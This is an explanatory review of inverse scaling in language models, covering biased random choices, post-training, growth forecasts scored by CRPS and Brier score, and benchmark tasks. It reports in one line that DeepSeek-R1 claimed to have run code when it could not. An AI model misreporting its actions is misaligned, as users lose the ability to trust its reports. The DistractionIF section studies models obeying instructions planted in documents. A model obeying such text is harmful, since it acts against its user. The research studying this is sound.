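GPT-4 and Llama 3 were more biased than the older GPT-3.5 in their pattern of switches and runs. GPT-3.5 produced some long runs and was about as hard to predict as a person. This is not clear evidence of inverse scaling, because GPT-3.5 was at least as biased as GPT-4 on other measures. At a temperature of 1, single flips were heads 90% of the time for GPT-3.5 and 89% for GPT-4. The first flip of a sequence was heads 100% of the time for GPT-3.5 and 89% for GPT-4. GPT-3.5 also gave far more unusable answers, which the researchers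 discarded. The two models differ in training as well as capability, so none of these differences can be attributed to size alone.

Simple memorisation doesn't explain the switching. The researchers searched large collections of text and found hardly any written-out coin flips. Most sequences of the letters H and T came from computer code, and in six collections an H was followed by another H between 62% and 81% of the time, whereas the models tend to switch. The models also switched too often when the prompt described dice, random walks or the assignment of patients to a treatment, though not always to the same degree. The models may have learned from people's writing a general idea of what randomness looks like, but the experiments don't establish this.

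The format of the answer can change the direction of the measured bias. Llama 3 switched 65% of the time when it put spaces between the letters and 38% when it ran them together, so results from a single prompt can be misleading.

### Post-training or size?

The strongest evidence on post-training comes from Ansari, who calculated the models' probabilities directly instead of counting answers, which removes sampling error. For each number from 1 to 30, he multiplied the probabilities of the tokens that spell it by the probability that the model would then stop. He measured each distribution's distance from uniform as the share of probability that would have to move to make it even. The distance is 0 for a perfect generator and 0.967 for a model that always gives the same number.

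In all 15 pairs of models that he could compare, the post-trained model was further from uniform than its base model. If post-training were equally likely to move a model towards or away from uniform, and the pairs were independent, all 15 would move in the same direction about once in 16,000 times. The pairs aren't fully independent, because several come from the same developer. The largest change was in Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters, whose distance from uniform rose from 0.135 to 0.966. After post-training, it answered 17 with a probability above 99.9%.

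Size had no such consistent effect. The results for four sizes of Qwen2.5 show the base and post-trained models moving in different directions.

| Parameters | Base model's distance from uniform | Post-trained model's distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.36 | 0.63 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| 3 billion | 0.24 | 0.91 |
| 7 billion | 0.11 | 0.78 |

The two larger base models were closer to uniform than the two smaller ones, but among the post-trained models, the larger two were further from uniform. The Qwen3 models did not follow this pattern, because their largest base model was the least uniform. But in each of the four families that include several sizes, every post-trained model was further from uniform than every base model. Ansari draws no conclusion about size, since models of different sizes can also differ in design and training, and he tested none with more than 8 billion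 parameters.

The comparison of base and post-trained models isn't perfectly controlled, because the base models saw two solved examples in the prompt while the post-trained ones received an ordinary chat message. The difference in format could explain some of the gap, but probably not a jump from 0.135 to 0.966.

Post-training also changed which numbers the models avoided. Base models chose the first and last numbers in the range less often than chance would predict, and post-trained models almost never chose them. Base models did not avoid multiples of 10, but post-trained models almost never chose them when picking from 1 to 100. Ansari points out that Kubovy and Psotka's explanation of human choices does not include avoiding round numbers, though people may still avoid them. Coronado-Blázquez cites a YouTube channel's informal survey of 200,000 people, in which multiples of 10 were the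 least popular numbers.

No number was the favourite in every model. The probability of 17 rose in ten of the 15 pairs and fell in five. Post-training seems to concentrate probability on one number, which varies between models.

One possible reason is that reinforcement learning rewards individual answers, not distributions. Suppose the people who rate answers like 7 slightly more than the other numbers from 1 to 10. The average reward is then highest if the model always answers 7. Developers usually limit this with a penalty for moving away from the earlier model, and the best probability for each answer is then proportional to

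p₀ × exp(r / β)

where p₀ is its earlier probability, r its reward and β the strength of the penalty. If every number starts at 10% and the reward for 7 is higher by 0.2, its probability rises to 45% when β is 0.1, and to 86% when β is 0.05. A slight preference among raters can thus become a strong one in the model.

That cannot be the whole cause, because training on example answers alone also has an effect. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared the base versions of Llama 3.1 with four post-trained versions, at 8 and 70 billion parameters. Each model generated 1,500 numbers between 0 and 10, one per request. The numbers from all the post-trained versions were much further from uniform than the base model's, and most of these versions strongly favoured 7. The version trained only on example answers was the least biased of the four,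 while Meta's own assistant was the most biased and chose 7 most of the time. The base models also slightly favoured 7, so post-training may have exaggerated an existing bias.

In this test, the larger model was further from uniform than the smaller one for every version, including the base model. This fits inverse scaling, but the trend reversed when the post-trained versions wrote ten numbers in one answer, partly because they avoided repeats. Ten fair draws from 11 numbers usually contain about three repeats, and they contain none only about once in 650 times, but the post-trained models most often produced no repeats. Their numbers looked evenly spread because each list included almost every number once. A PIN or password written this way would be easier to guess, since an attacker could ignore every code with a repeated digit.

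Games also gave mixed results. In rock-paper-scissors, the models played an opponent that could see their probabilities and chose the best reply to the most likely move. The 70-billion-parameter base model lost 49% of rounds and won 34%, slightly better than the 8-billion one. Meta's assistant got worse with size, losing 58% of rounds at 8 billion parameters and 67% at 70 billion.

Abaskohi and colleagues tested several families of post-trained models on a wider range of distributions, and these also disagree about size.

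| Family | Smaller model | Problems solved | Larger model | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 6.5% | 70 billion | 16.6% |
| Nemotron 3 | 30 billion | 20.8% | 120 billion | 32.6% |
| GPT-4o | mini (size unpublished) | 9.6% | full (size unpublished) | 23.9% |
| Qwen3.5 | 2 billion | 17.7% | 397 billion | 3.4% |

The larger model did better in three families and much worse in the fourth. Greater capability did not reliably help either. GPT-5.4 solved 15.2% of the problems, while the older GPT-4o solved 23.9%.

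The same benchmark gives less clear evidence about post-training. The paper describes small gains from instruction tuning in three models. But for Qwen3.5 with 2 billion parameters, the separate scores for text and code problems combine to 13.3% after tuning, slightly below the base model's 16.6%. The problems also require more than an even spread, and a base model may give answers that are impossible under the target distribution. There is therefore good evidence that post-training narrows choices among equally good answers, but it may not harm every kind of random output.

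### Remedies

The most reliable remedy is to let ordinary software produce the randomness. Python's random-number generator matched the target on every problem in UnpredictaBench, as expected, because the same procedure produced the reference samples. A model that can run code only needs to call such a generator and report the result. Users should check that the call took place, since DeepSeek-R1 claimed to have run code when it couldn't.

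Alternatively, a user can supply a random number for the model to convert into an outcome. To imitate a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, the model would answer heads whenever a supplied number between 0 and 1 is below 0.6. Gu and colleagues, whom Abaskohi and colleagues cite, found that leading models can convert random seeds this way even though they sample poorly on their own.

Asking the model to invent the seed is less dependable, but a long string can contain more randomness than a single choice. Suppose a model writes 20 letters, each with a 90% chance of being H, and answers heads if the number of Hs is even. Heads would come up 50.6% of the time if the letters were independent, but in practice each letter depends on the earlier ones. Llama 3's fixed opening would add almost no randomness, and the model might also miscount.

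For models whose probabilities are visible, Ansari also suggests discarding invalid answers, rescaling the probabilities of the valid ones and sampling from the result. This would prevent invalid answers but not the bias, because he found that same rescaled distribution to be far from uniform. To remove the bias, the user would have to ignore the model's probabilities and give every valid number the same probability.

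Changing the temperature has a larger measured effect on some models. Nemotron 3 Super solved 5.2% of the text and code problems in UnpredictaBench at a temperature of 0.1 and 39.6% at 1.2, but higher temperatures made extreme errors slightly worse for OLMo 3, a weaker model. High temperatures can also make the output unusable, however. In the tests by Coronado-Blázquez, between 10% and 15% of GPT-4o-mini's answers contained nonsense at a temperature of 2. Van Koevering and Kleinberg stopped at 1.5 because they could no longer read coin flips from the output.

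Longer reasoning helped less, raising the share of problems solved by 0 to 3.5 percentage points across four models in UnpredictaBench. One of them, Qwen3.5 with 35 billion parameters, gained nothing because it kept giving the same final number, although its reasoning mentioned a much wider range of numbers.

Developers can also train models for variety. Abaskohi and colleagues cite work in which further training on a model's own answers, sampled at a different temperature, restored some of the variety that earlier training had removed. But a model can give varied answers without giving each one at the right frequency. Abaskohi and colleagues compared seven models on NoveltyBench, which tests how much a model's answers differ. Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters gave the most varied answers but was near the bottom at matching a target distribution.

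## Forecasts of growth that may collapse

A forecast of a quantity, like a simulated coin, can get the most likely answer right but the rest of the distribution wrong. In May 2026, Merrill and colleagues reported that more capable models gave worse distributions for quantities whose growth speeds up and may suddenly reverse, such as weekly cases in an epidemic. But when the researchers turned some of the same forecasts into answers to yes/no questions, the more capable models did better. The results differ because the two scores treat very high forecasts differently.

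### Scoring a range of outcomes

Forecasters can describe a range of outcomes by its percentiles. If a forecaster's 90th percentile for next month's cases is 500, she sees a 10% chance of more than 500. The pinball loss scores a percentile like this. For a forecast q, an outcome y and a level τ (0.9 for the 90th percentile), it is

τ(y − q) if the outcome is above the forecast

(1 − τ)(q − y) if the outcome is below it

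For a forecast of the 90th percentile, each case above the forecast adds 0.9 to the loss and each case below it adds 0.1. The expected loss is lowest when the outcome has a 10% chance of exceeding the forecast, so forecasters do best by stating the percentile they believe.

Suppose two forecasters both see a 30% chance of more than 200 cases, but the cautious one puts the 90th percentile at 500 and the bold one puts it at 5,000. There will be 100 cases if the growth stops and 4,000 if it continues. Either way, the two forecasters will get equal Brier scores on whether there are more than 200 cases.

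| Outcome | Brier score of both | Pinball loss of the cautious forecaster | Pinball loss of the bold forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 cases | 0.09 | 40 | 490 |
| 4,000 cases | 0.49 | 3,150 | 100 |

The bold forecaster loses 450 more if the growth stops and 3,050 less if it continues, so on this measure she does worse on average when the chance of continued growth is below 450/3,500, or about 13%. This threshold is above 10% because her 90th percentile of 5,000 is too high even if the growth continues. If it were exactly 4,000, she would break even at 10%.

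The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) covers the whole distribution. It is

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

where F(x) is the stated probability that the outcome is at most x, and 1{y ≤ x} is 1 if the outcome is at most x and 0 if it isn't. The squared term is the Brier score for the question "Will there be at most x cases?", so the CRPS adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold. It also equals twice the average pinball loss over all percentiles. Lower is better for both scores, but a Brier score for one question can't exceed 1, while the CRPS is measured in cases and has no upper limit.

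### A strategy game

The first experiment by Merrill and colleagues uses a benchmark from *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026), a separate paper by the same three researchers. The benchmark uses Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which computer-controlled civilisations found cities, trade and fight. A model reads a report on the first 60 turns and forecasts the state of the game 30 to 210 turns later, giving the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles of each quantity. The games are simulated, so no model's training text can have included their outcomes.

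In one report, a civilisation's treasury grows from 148 gold at turn 40 to 279 at turn 60. At turn 270, it would hold about 1,650 gold if it kept gaining the same amount per turn, or about 217,000 if it kept growing by the same percentage. In 91% of cases, however, the treasury ended more than 40% below its peak.

Merrill and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between 28 models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index and their average CRPS, with the sign set so that +1 would mean more capable models always forecast better. The correlation was +0.67 at 30 turns and −0.42 at 210 turns. As a rough guide, if scores were normally distributed, −0.42 would mean that the more capable of two randomly chosen models forecasts worse about 64% of the time.

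The decline appeared in quantities that can collapse. At 210 turns, the correlation was −0.46 for the treasury, −0.36 for territory, −0.12 for population and −0.10 for the number of cities. It was +0.22 for the number of known technologies, which can't fall in this game, and +0.12 for the overall score. Only the treasury result was statistically significant on its own. Without the treasury, the combined result for the other quantities that can collapse was −0.42 at 180 turns and −0.26 at 210 turns, which was no longer significant.

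Misreading the reports is an unlikely cause. When Lee and colleagues asked about figures already in the report, the nine models they examined most closely made almost no errors. The long forecasts are probably hard for people too. In a pilot with ten people and 24 questions, the average participant scored slightly worse than someone who spread the probability evenly over the allowed answers.

### Epidemics and straight lines

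A treasury can grow quickly and then collapse, so the game doesn't show whether the growth or the collapse causes the problem. Merrill and colleagues separated the two with simulated data. They generated 50 epidemics with a standard model that divides a population into people who are susceptible, infected or recovered. New infections each day are

β × S × I / N

where S is the number of susceptible people, I the number infected, N the population and β the rate of transmission. Cases grow faster and faster at first, because each infected person infects others. Growth ends when too few susceptible people remain. If each infected person initially passes the disease to two others, the number infected begins to fall once about half the population has caught it. On a random day between 70 and 149, the simulation also cuts transmission by 30% to 70%, as a public-health measure might. The models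 saw 60 days of history and forecast up to 210 days ahead.

For comparison, the researchers made series that grow in a straight line and then crash in the same way. In one version the series recovers, and in another the drop is permanent. The table gives the rank correlations between capability and accuracy, measured by CRPS, for the main experiments, which each used 27 to 30 models.

| Series | Rank correlation |
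|---|---|
| Strategy game, 30 turns ahead | +0.67 |
| Strategy game, 210 turns ahead | −0.42 |
| Simulated epidemics | −0.62 |
| Straight-line growth, temporary crash | +0.61 |
| Straight-line growth, permanent drop | +0.70 |
| COVID-19 cases in 60 country series | −0.51 |
| Measles cases, 16 weeks ahead | −0.40 |

More capable models did better on the straight-line trends even though these also crashed, so a crash alone is not enough to produce the decline. The researchers conclude that accelerating growth combined with a possible collapse causes it. They did not test accelerating growth that continues, where a bold forecast would be right.

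They also found inverse scaling in house prices in 19 US metropolitan areas and in 12 episodes of hyperinflation, but the samples are so small that they treat these results as evidence only of the effect's direction. They found no inverse scaling for influenza, whose seasons also rise and fall, so the pattern doesn't appear in every disease with that shape.

The measles test is the broadest, covering 1,339 seasons in individual US states between 1928 and 1962, before the vaccine. It includes every season with enough weekly data and a peak above 50 cases, whether the outbreak was mild or severe. Models received 12 weeks of case counts. The correlation at 20 weeks was −0.41, almost the same as at 16.

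### Why the Brier score reverses the result

The game also has yes/no questions, such as whether a civilisation will have more than 25 cities at turn 240. More capable models did better on these questions at every horizon. Lee and colleagues report correlations of +0.29 to +0.63 for 31 models.

Those are separate questions, so a model might answer them more carefully. Merrill and colleagues ruled this out by deriving yes/no answers from the percentile forecasts. They set a threshold at the median outcome for each quantity and horizon, used each model's five percentiles to estimate the probability it gave to an outcome above the threshold, and calculated the Brier score. For the four quantities that can collapse, capability correlated with accuracy at +0.50 by the Brier score and −0.51 by CRPS, even though both scores were calculated from the same forecasts.

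For measles at 16 weeks, the correlation was positive at all nine thresholds the researchers tried, from the 10th to the 90th percentile of the actual outcomes. Since the CRPS adds up the Brier scores at all thresholds, the more capable models probably lost most of their advantage at thresholds above nearly all the real case counts.

Suppose, for example, that no state has more than 1,000 cases in a week, but a model gives a 10% chance of exceeding each threshold from 1,000 to 101,000. Its Brier score at each threshold is 0.01, which is close to perfect. Over 100,000 thresholds, however, these small errors add 1,000 to the CRPS. By comparison, the three versions of Mistral Large, which were among the best at forecasting measles, had an average CRPS of only about 390 to 420.

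The appropriate score depends on the decision. A hospital that will open another ward if cases exceed 200 needs only the probability that they will. If it is deciding how many beds to buy, it also needs to know how far cases might rise above 200, and a 90th percentile that is far too high could mislead it.

Existing tests of AI forecasters mostly use yes/no questions. ForecastBench, for example, uses a Brier index adjusted for question difficulty, according to Epoch AI. Such a score can miss this kind of error. Merrill and colleagues recommend either scoring the whole distribution or calculating Brier scores at a range of high thresholds. Their measles results suggest the second method works only if some thresholds lie far beyond past outcomes.

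### Size and post-training in Llama 3.1

The comparisons across companies measure capability without varying it, so they can't identify its effect. Merrill and colleagues varied size and post-training directly by comparing the 70- and 405-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, each as a base model and after post-training.

Base models often fail to return percentiles in the requested format, so the researchers gave all four models only a row of numbers, with no instructions, and had them continue it ten times. They used 100 simulated epidemics and 100 straight lines without a crash. The table shows the CRPS 210 days ahead. The trimmed mean is an average that leaves out the most extreme series at both ends.

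| Model | Median, epidemics | Trimmed mean, epidemics | Median, straight lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion, base | 190 | 3,100 | 5.3 |
| 70 billion, post-trained | 230 | 1.1 million | 6.4 |
| 405 billion, base | 680 | 67,000 | 5.4 |
| 405 billion, post-trained | 23,000 | 3.6 × 10¹⁶ | 5.4 |

Even without post-training, the larger model forecast epidemics worse than the smaller one, with a median error 3.6 times as high and a trimmed mean error about 22 times as high. Post-training increased the error further, mostly in the larger model. In the smaller model, it barely changed the error on a typical epidemic but raised it at least tenfold in 41% of epidemics. In the larger model, it raised the median error 34-fold and the error in 63% of epidemics at least tenfold. These effects did not appear in forecasts 16 days ahead, where no epidemic showed a tenfold increase at either model size.

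The enormous numbers come from extrapolating exponential growth. Cases that rise by 10% a day for 210 days multiply by about 490 million. The simulated populations never exceeded one million people, but the prompt didn't indicate that the numbers were people, so the models had no information about this limit. A model told that it was forecasting an epidemic in a town might behave very differently.

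The experiment is the study's best evidence that size itself can do harm, although it compares only two sizes from one family. It also can't show which part of post-training is responsible, since Meta doesn't release versions from the intermediate stages. The straight lines in this experiment never crash, so unlike the earlier comparison, it doesn't separate accelerating growth from collapse. Merrill and colleagues also cite some earlier support for the effect of post-training, a 2023 study in which the chat versions of Llama 2 forecast worse than the base versions by CRPS.

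### Naming the subject of the forecast

In the basic tests on real data, the prompt didn't say what the numbers measured. A model told that they describe an epidemic might allow for the usual decline, so Merrill and colleagues also ran tests that named the subject. This removed the inverse scaling for COVID-19 but only weakened it for measles, house prices and the simulated epidemics. On a smaller set of eight measles seasons with the disease named, the correlation was about −0.25.

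Naming made no difference for hyperinflation, and a direct hint about a change of regime made the forecasts worse. The models knew the history, however. When asked what was happening to each country's economy in the period concerned, four of them identified the crisis in 46 of 48 answers. Both misses were about Indonesia from 1993 to 1997, where the models described the boom but not the currency collapse that began in late 1997. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the least capable of the four, identified all 12 crises.

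The researchers leave the reason to later work, but the last step may depend on what the remembered facts imply. A model told that a series shows COVID-19 cases may recall how the pandemic's waves rose and fell. If so, part of the improvement is look-ahead bias, because a forecaster at the time could not have known this. But recalling that a country had hyperinflation supports a very high forecast without revealing the month prices stabilised.

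A model may also identify a risk without changing its forecast. Merrill and colleagues found that models sometimes mentioned a possible change of regime in the middle of a forecast and then dismissed it.

### A few very large errors

Merrill and colleagues attribute the decline to overcommitment to growth. They argue that more capable models detect growth better and raise their upper percentiles, which improves their forecasts in the rare cases where growth continues but harms them more in the common cases where it stops.

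Some figures in their appendix fit this account poorly. In the measles test, 79% of outcomes 16 weeks ahead were above the average model's 90th percentile, and 90% were above its median. In the game, 39% of outcomes for the quantities that can collapse were above the 90th percentile at 210 turns. If the percentiles had been right, only 10% of outcomes would have been above the 90th. The upper percentiles were therefore typically too low, and the more capable models, which set theirs higher, came closer to 10%.

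In the two-forecaster example, outcomes that are high this often would favour the bold forecaster. More capable models could still have a worse average if they overshot by huge amounts in a minority of cases. The measles results show signs of this. The average CRPS was above 100,000 for o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and a reasoning version of Grok 4.1, compared with about 400 for the Mistral models. Across 1,339 series, a single forecast with a CRPS of 134 million would be enough to raise the average to 100,000. DeepSeek-V3 ranks in the lower third of the models by capability, so such errors aren't limited to the most capable ones.

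Rank correlations only partly protect against the effect of extreme forecasts. The worst model can only come last, however bad it is, but the researchers rank models by their average scores, and one extreme series can determine a model's average. In the Llama comparison, the medians show that the larger post-trained model also did badly on typical epidemics. Comparing medians for measles would show whether the same is true there. If a few absurd forecasts cause most of the error, users could prevent much of it by capping forecasts at a feasible maximum, such as the state's population.

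The overcommitment account fits the treasury forecasts best. Lee and colleagues report that about half of the treasury outcomes fell below the stated 10th percentile at the two longest horizons. Those forecasts were therefore too high. More capable models gave wider ranges in the game, so they weren't overconfident in the sense of being too sure of one figure. The gap between the 10th and 50th percentiles widened with capability almost as consistently as the gap between the 50th and 90th. Merrill and colleagues emphasise the upper end of the distribution, but its centre also seems to have risen in the game.

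### The choice of cases and models

Merrill and colleagues chose COVID-19, house prices and hyperinflation because each series had already collapsed or reversed. This lets them test how models respond to such a reversal, but it doesn't show how often the problem would arise in ordinary use. A forecaster who always expects growth to continue will do badly on a set of series that all collapsed, but might do well on a mixed set. The measles seasons avoid most of this problem, though outbreaks of a disease that returns every few years all end in a similar way.

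The game provides fewer independent tests than its number of questions suggests. There are 330 percentile questions at each horizon, which matches six quantities for five civilisations in each of 11 games. A war can affect several civilisations at once, so their results are related. The published confidence intervals come from resampling the models while keeping the questions fixed, so they measure how much the result depends on which models were included, but not how much it might change with 11 other games.

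Many of the models are variants of one another, so they aren't independent. To account for this, Merrill and colleagues randomly picked one model from each of 16 groups of related releases. They repeated this 10,000 times, and the correlation was negative every time, both in the game at 210 turns and for measles at 16 weeks. Among OpenAI's ten models, the correlation was −0.80 for the quantities that can collapse, with a p-value of 0.008, so differences between companies don't fully explain the result.

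Other checks were less reassuring. Removing the three Mistral models from the measles test halved the correlation to −0.20, which could easily be due to chance. Among Anthropic's five models, the correlation in the game was −0.82, but the p-value was 0.13. The paper calls 0.13 the lowest p-value possible with five models, but elsewhere gives the minimum as about 0.017.

Reasoning settings don't explain the trend. Some of the most capable models in the game had extended reasoning switched off, which might have put them at a disadvantage, but the correlation at 210 turns was stronger among the 11 models that did reason at length (−0.56) than among all 28 (−0.42). Most models used little or no reasoning in the tests on epidemics and prices. When three of them repeated part of the measles test with extended reasoning, their scores changed little at the longest horizons, although GPT-5.1 improved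 at 8 and 12 weeks.

The range of models also limits the conclusion. The researchers left a model out of a test on epidemics or prices if it gave usable forecasts for fewer than 80% of the series, and two of the three smaller models they tried to add fell short in every such test. Some models started explaining how they would build a forecasting model and never gave a forecast. If such failures counted as bad forecasts, performance might rise from the weakest models to the middle of the range and then fall, which would be inverted-U scaling.

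### Newer models in the same game

The most capable model in the study was Claude Opus 4.6. *CivWorldBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a related benchmark also built on Freeciv, tested 11 models, including the later Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The models forecast 11 quantities up to 300 turns ahead, again with five percentiles. More capable models did better, with rank correlations of +0.67 to +0.92 between forecasting skill and an index of general capability in three versions of the test.

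Li and colleagues score the forecasts differently, so their seemingly opposite result may not be a contradiction. They measure treasury and population on a logarithmic scale, which greatly reduces the penalty for an extreme forecast. If the outcome is 100 and a model's 90th percentile is 5 million instead of 5,000, the pinball loss rises from 490 to about 500,000 on an ordinary scale, but only from 0.39 to 1.08 on the logarithmic scale.

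The researchers also compare each model's loss with that of a simple extrapolation of the trend, and they limit how bad the resulting score can be within each game and group of quantities, so a single absurd forecast can't dominate the average. They count missing answers as failures, which lowers the scores of weaker models that can't complete the task and may strengthen the positive correlation. They also modified the game so that civilisations start at peace and can end their wars.

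The two results are therefore compatible, since more capable models may forecast better in most cases and still produce more of the enormous errors that show up only in an unbounded score. Alternatively, newer models may have stopped making those errors. Scoring the newer forecasts in gold and people instead of logarithms would help distinguish these explanations.

Another part of the benchmark tests whether models exaggerate change. Li and colleagues altered a saved game, for example by adding gold to a treasury, and had the models predict the effect. A model that predicted no effect would score 0. Nine of the 11 models scored below −0.3 in the main version, largely because they overestimated the changes, and they reacted about as strongly to alterations chosen to have little effect. Claude Opus 5 came closest to zero, at −0.08. More capable models generally did better on this test, with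 rank correlations of +0.58 to +0.76. These scores also use the logarithmic scale and a lower limit.

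## Whether size is the cause

When a larger model is less accurate than a smaller one, the number of parameters is only one possible reason. The larger model may also have trained on more text, had different post-training or written longer answers. Or the researchers may have picked questions on which it happened to do badly. The comparison of Llama 3.1 models on simulated epidemics separated the effect of size from that of post-training, but few other studies do.

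### An easier question inside the harder one

McKenzie and colleagues attribute inverse scaling on four of the prize tasks to a distractor task, an easier question that models answer instead of the real one. When asked to complete "A beagle is not a type of ...", small models guess, medium-sized models ignore the "not" and answer "dog", and the largest may answer the real question.

A simple formula shows how knowing more can lower the score. Suppose a model knows the relevant fact for a share k of the questions and guesses between two options on the rest. When it knows the fact, it accounts for the "not" a share n of the time and otherwise picks the wrong option. Its expected accuracy is

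(1 − k)/2 + kn

The figures below are invented.

| Model | Facts known (k) | Negation handled (n) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10% | 0% | 45% |
| Medium | 80% | 10% | 18% |
| Large | 95% | 90% | 88% |

Every extra fact lowers accuracy when n is below one half and raises it when n is above one half. Two models of the same size could therefore show opposite trends if one handles negation better.

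The beagle question comes from NeQA, whose creators took questions containing "is" from an existing multiple-choice test and added "not" by a simple rule, which reverses the right answer. In Sig Figs, another task in the group, the model must round 93786.33378597 to two significant digits, choosing between 94000 and 93786.33. Some larger models consistently choose the second, which is correct to two decimal places. In Pattern Match Suppression, the model is told to produce a sequence that alternates between A and B "but ending unexpectedly", and is given A, B, A, B, A. The right continuation is another A. Small models sometimes choose it, perhaps because they haven't picked up the pattern, while most of the larger ones never do.

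The distractor account is still a hypothesis. It can explain almost any fall and recovery in hindsight, but it doesn't predict the model size at which the recovery will start. Researchers could test models on the easier question separately, but that wouldn't fully isolate its effect, because skill at the easier question can also help with the harder one. For example, a model that doesn't know what a beagle is can only guess at the negated question.

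### What happened in PaLM

Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, gave all eleven prize tasks to four PaLM models with 1, 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. The largest used about 4.5 times as much training compute as any model in the contest.

| Trend in PaLM | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Inverse scaling | Into the Unknown, Pattern Match Suppression, Prompt Injection, Redefine |
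| U-shaped scaling | Hindsight Neglect, Memo Trap, Modus Tollens, NeQA, Resisting Correction, Sig Figs |
| Steady improvement | Repetitive Algebra |

This tally of four, six and one comes from a later version of the paper, which covers all eleven tasks and uses the contest's exact prompts. Earlier versions give different counts because the first used modified prompts and the fourth was the first to include data from the contest's second round.

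McKenzie and colleagues agree that several of the PaLM curves turn upwards, but point out how little some of them recover. On NeQA, Modus Tollens, Resisting Correction and Memo Trap, the largest PaLM model still did worse than the smallest. The same was true of the four tasks with inverse scaling, making eight of the eleven tasks in total. Wei and colleagues also acknowledge that U-shaped scaling doesn't mean a task is solved.

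Four sizes are also few for judging the shape of a curve. Four scores in random order would fall and then rise a quarter of the time. The models differ in training data as well as parameters. The smallest trained on 40 billion tokens, while the compute figure for the largest implies about 780 billion, assuming six operations per parameter per token. The largest model had 540 times as many parameters and about 20 times as much training text, so the curve can't show which of the two mattered.

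The effect of size depended heavily on the prompt. When Wei and colleagues added one solved example, scaling became U-shaped or flat on the four tasks that had shown inverse scaling. When the example also included step-by-step reasoning, accuracy rose with every increase in model size on Into the Unknown, Pattern Match Suppression, Redefine and NeQA. On Redefine, this was partly because the reasoning lowered the smaller models' accuracy.

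On Modus Tollens, the example with reasoning brought every model close to 100%, even the one with a billion parameters. That result is less impressive because the right answer to every question in the task is "Yes", which the example reveals. But this can't be the whole explanation, because a solved example without reasoning contained the same "Yes", and the largest model still did no better than the smallest, or only slightly better.

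Given these results, a fixed limit on large models is unlikely to be the cause of the declines. The results are less reassuring about everyday use, because most people don't put solved examples in their prompts.

### More text, same number of parameters

Testing the same model at several points in its training can separate the effect of the amount of training text from that of the number of parameters. Michaelov and Bergen (2023) did this in *Emergent Inabilities?* with the eight Pythia models, which were all trained on the same 300 billion tokens. They tested eight copies of each model, the earliest saved after 4 billion tokens, on the ten prize tasks other than Prompt Injection and on two multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA.

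The largest model got worse during training on eight of the twelve tasks. The decline was steeper in larger models on five of these: both versions of TruthfulQA, Hindsight Neglect, Memo Trap and Pattern Match Suppression. Only the two largest models seemed to decline on Redefine, and only the largest did on Repetitive Algebra and Resisting Correction. NeQA, Sig Figs, Into the Unknown and Modus Tollens showed no clear pattern.

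A model's parameter count doesn't change during training, so these declines must come from the training itself. On the five tasks, further training had a worse effect on models with more parameters. This supports McKenzie and colleagues' decision to define "larger" by compute, and fits the idea that a model can get worse at a task by getting better at predicting text.

A trend can also reverse without much warning. On Resisting Correction, accuracy generally rose with both parameters and training, and the 12-billion-parameter model was among the best until its accuracy fell late in training. In a similar test by McKenzie and colleagues, summarised by Michaelov and Bergen, Anthropic's models with 13 and 52 billion parameters began to decline on NeQA, Sig Figs and Into the Unknown. The Pythia models may have shown no pattern on these tasks because they were too small.

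Michaelov and Bergen used only tasks on which researchers had already found inverse scaling, so their results don't show how often further training makes a model worse at ordinary tasks. They also treated the 64 saved copies as separate observations in their statistical tests, although eight copies of one model have a lot in common. The very small p-values therefore make the evidence look stronger than it is.

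### Stray instructions in a document

Post-training teaches models to follow instructions, which can do harm when a document contains instructions that the user didn't write. Su, Xu and colleagues (2026) test this in *The Curse of Helpfulness* with a benchmark called DistractionIF. A model receives a task, such as translating a document that contains three stray remarks that look like instructions, for example "Output as JSON". The model should translate these remarks instead of obeying them. It passes if GPT-4o judges that it did the task, obeyed none of the three remarks and kept the right format.

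With extended reasoning switched off, the average pass rate in the Qwen3 family fell from 66.0% for the model with 0.6 billion parameters to 37.6% for the one with 235 billion. The largest is also a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only about 22 billion of its parameters for each token, while the smallest is a dense model, which uses all of them. This difference in design can't explain the whole decline, because scores also fell with size among the dense models, which go up to 32 billion parameters.

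The scoring may favour small models. Three of the five criteria concern the stray remarks and only one concerns doing the task, so a clumsy, literal translation could pass. The trend also doesn't extend to every large model, since the leading commercial models generally did better, though none was fully reliable. Extended reasoning made the dense Qwen3 models worse but helped the mixture-of-experts ones.

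Further post-training removed much of the problem. Su and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning on 2,000 similar examples, which raised its average pass rate across three prompt arrangements from 59.1% to 69.3%. The smallest model scored 66.0%, so a larger model can ignore stray instructions at least as well as a smaller one. The researchers trained only one size this way, so it is unclear whether larger models would still do worse after this training.

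The researchers also looked for the cause in the models' probabilities. Perplexity is the exponential of a model's average loss per token, so a low value means the model assigns the text a high probability. For the smallest model, answers that followed the stray remarks had 2.24 times the perplexity of correct answers. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the ratio was only 1.30, which the researchers interpret as a weaker ability to distinguish the two kinds of answer.

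The choice of examples is another possible explanation. All the distracted answers came from the 235-billion-parameter model, in 131 cases where it failed every criterion. The 32-billion-parameter model probably writes more like that model than the smallest model does. It might therefore assign those answers a higher probability because of their style, even if it recognised stray instructions as well as the smallest model did.

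### Declines that arise by luck

Choosing cases by their results can also make performance appear to decline with size when it doesn't. Suppose two models are both right 70% of the time, and each answers 50 independent questions. The gap between their scores has a standard deviation of about nine percentage points, and the larger model will trail by 10 points or more about 16% of the time. A researcher who ran 20 such tests and reported only the one with the largest decline would report a decline of at least 10 points 97% of the time.

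Longer tests reduce the problem. With 300 questions, the minimum for the Inverse Scaling Prize, the larger model would score at least 10 points lower by luck only about 0.4% of the time. The contest's private models also helped guard against it, and the PaLM and Pythia studies tested models that had not been used to choose the tasks. For DistractionIF's main scores, Google's Gemini 3 Pro generated the questions from randomly sampled tasks and stray remarks, so they were not chosen because larger models failed them.

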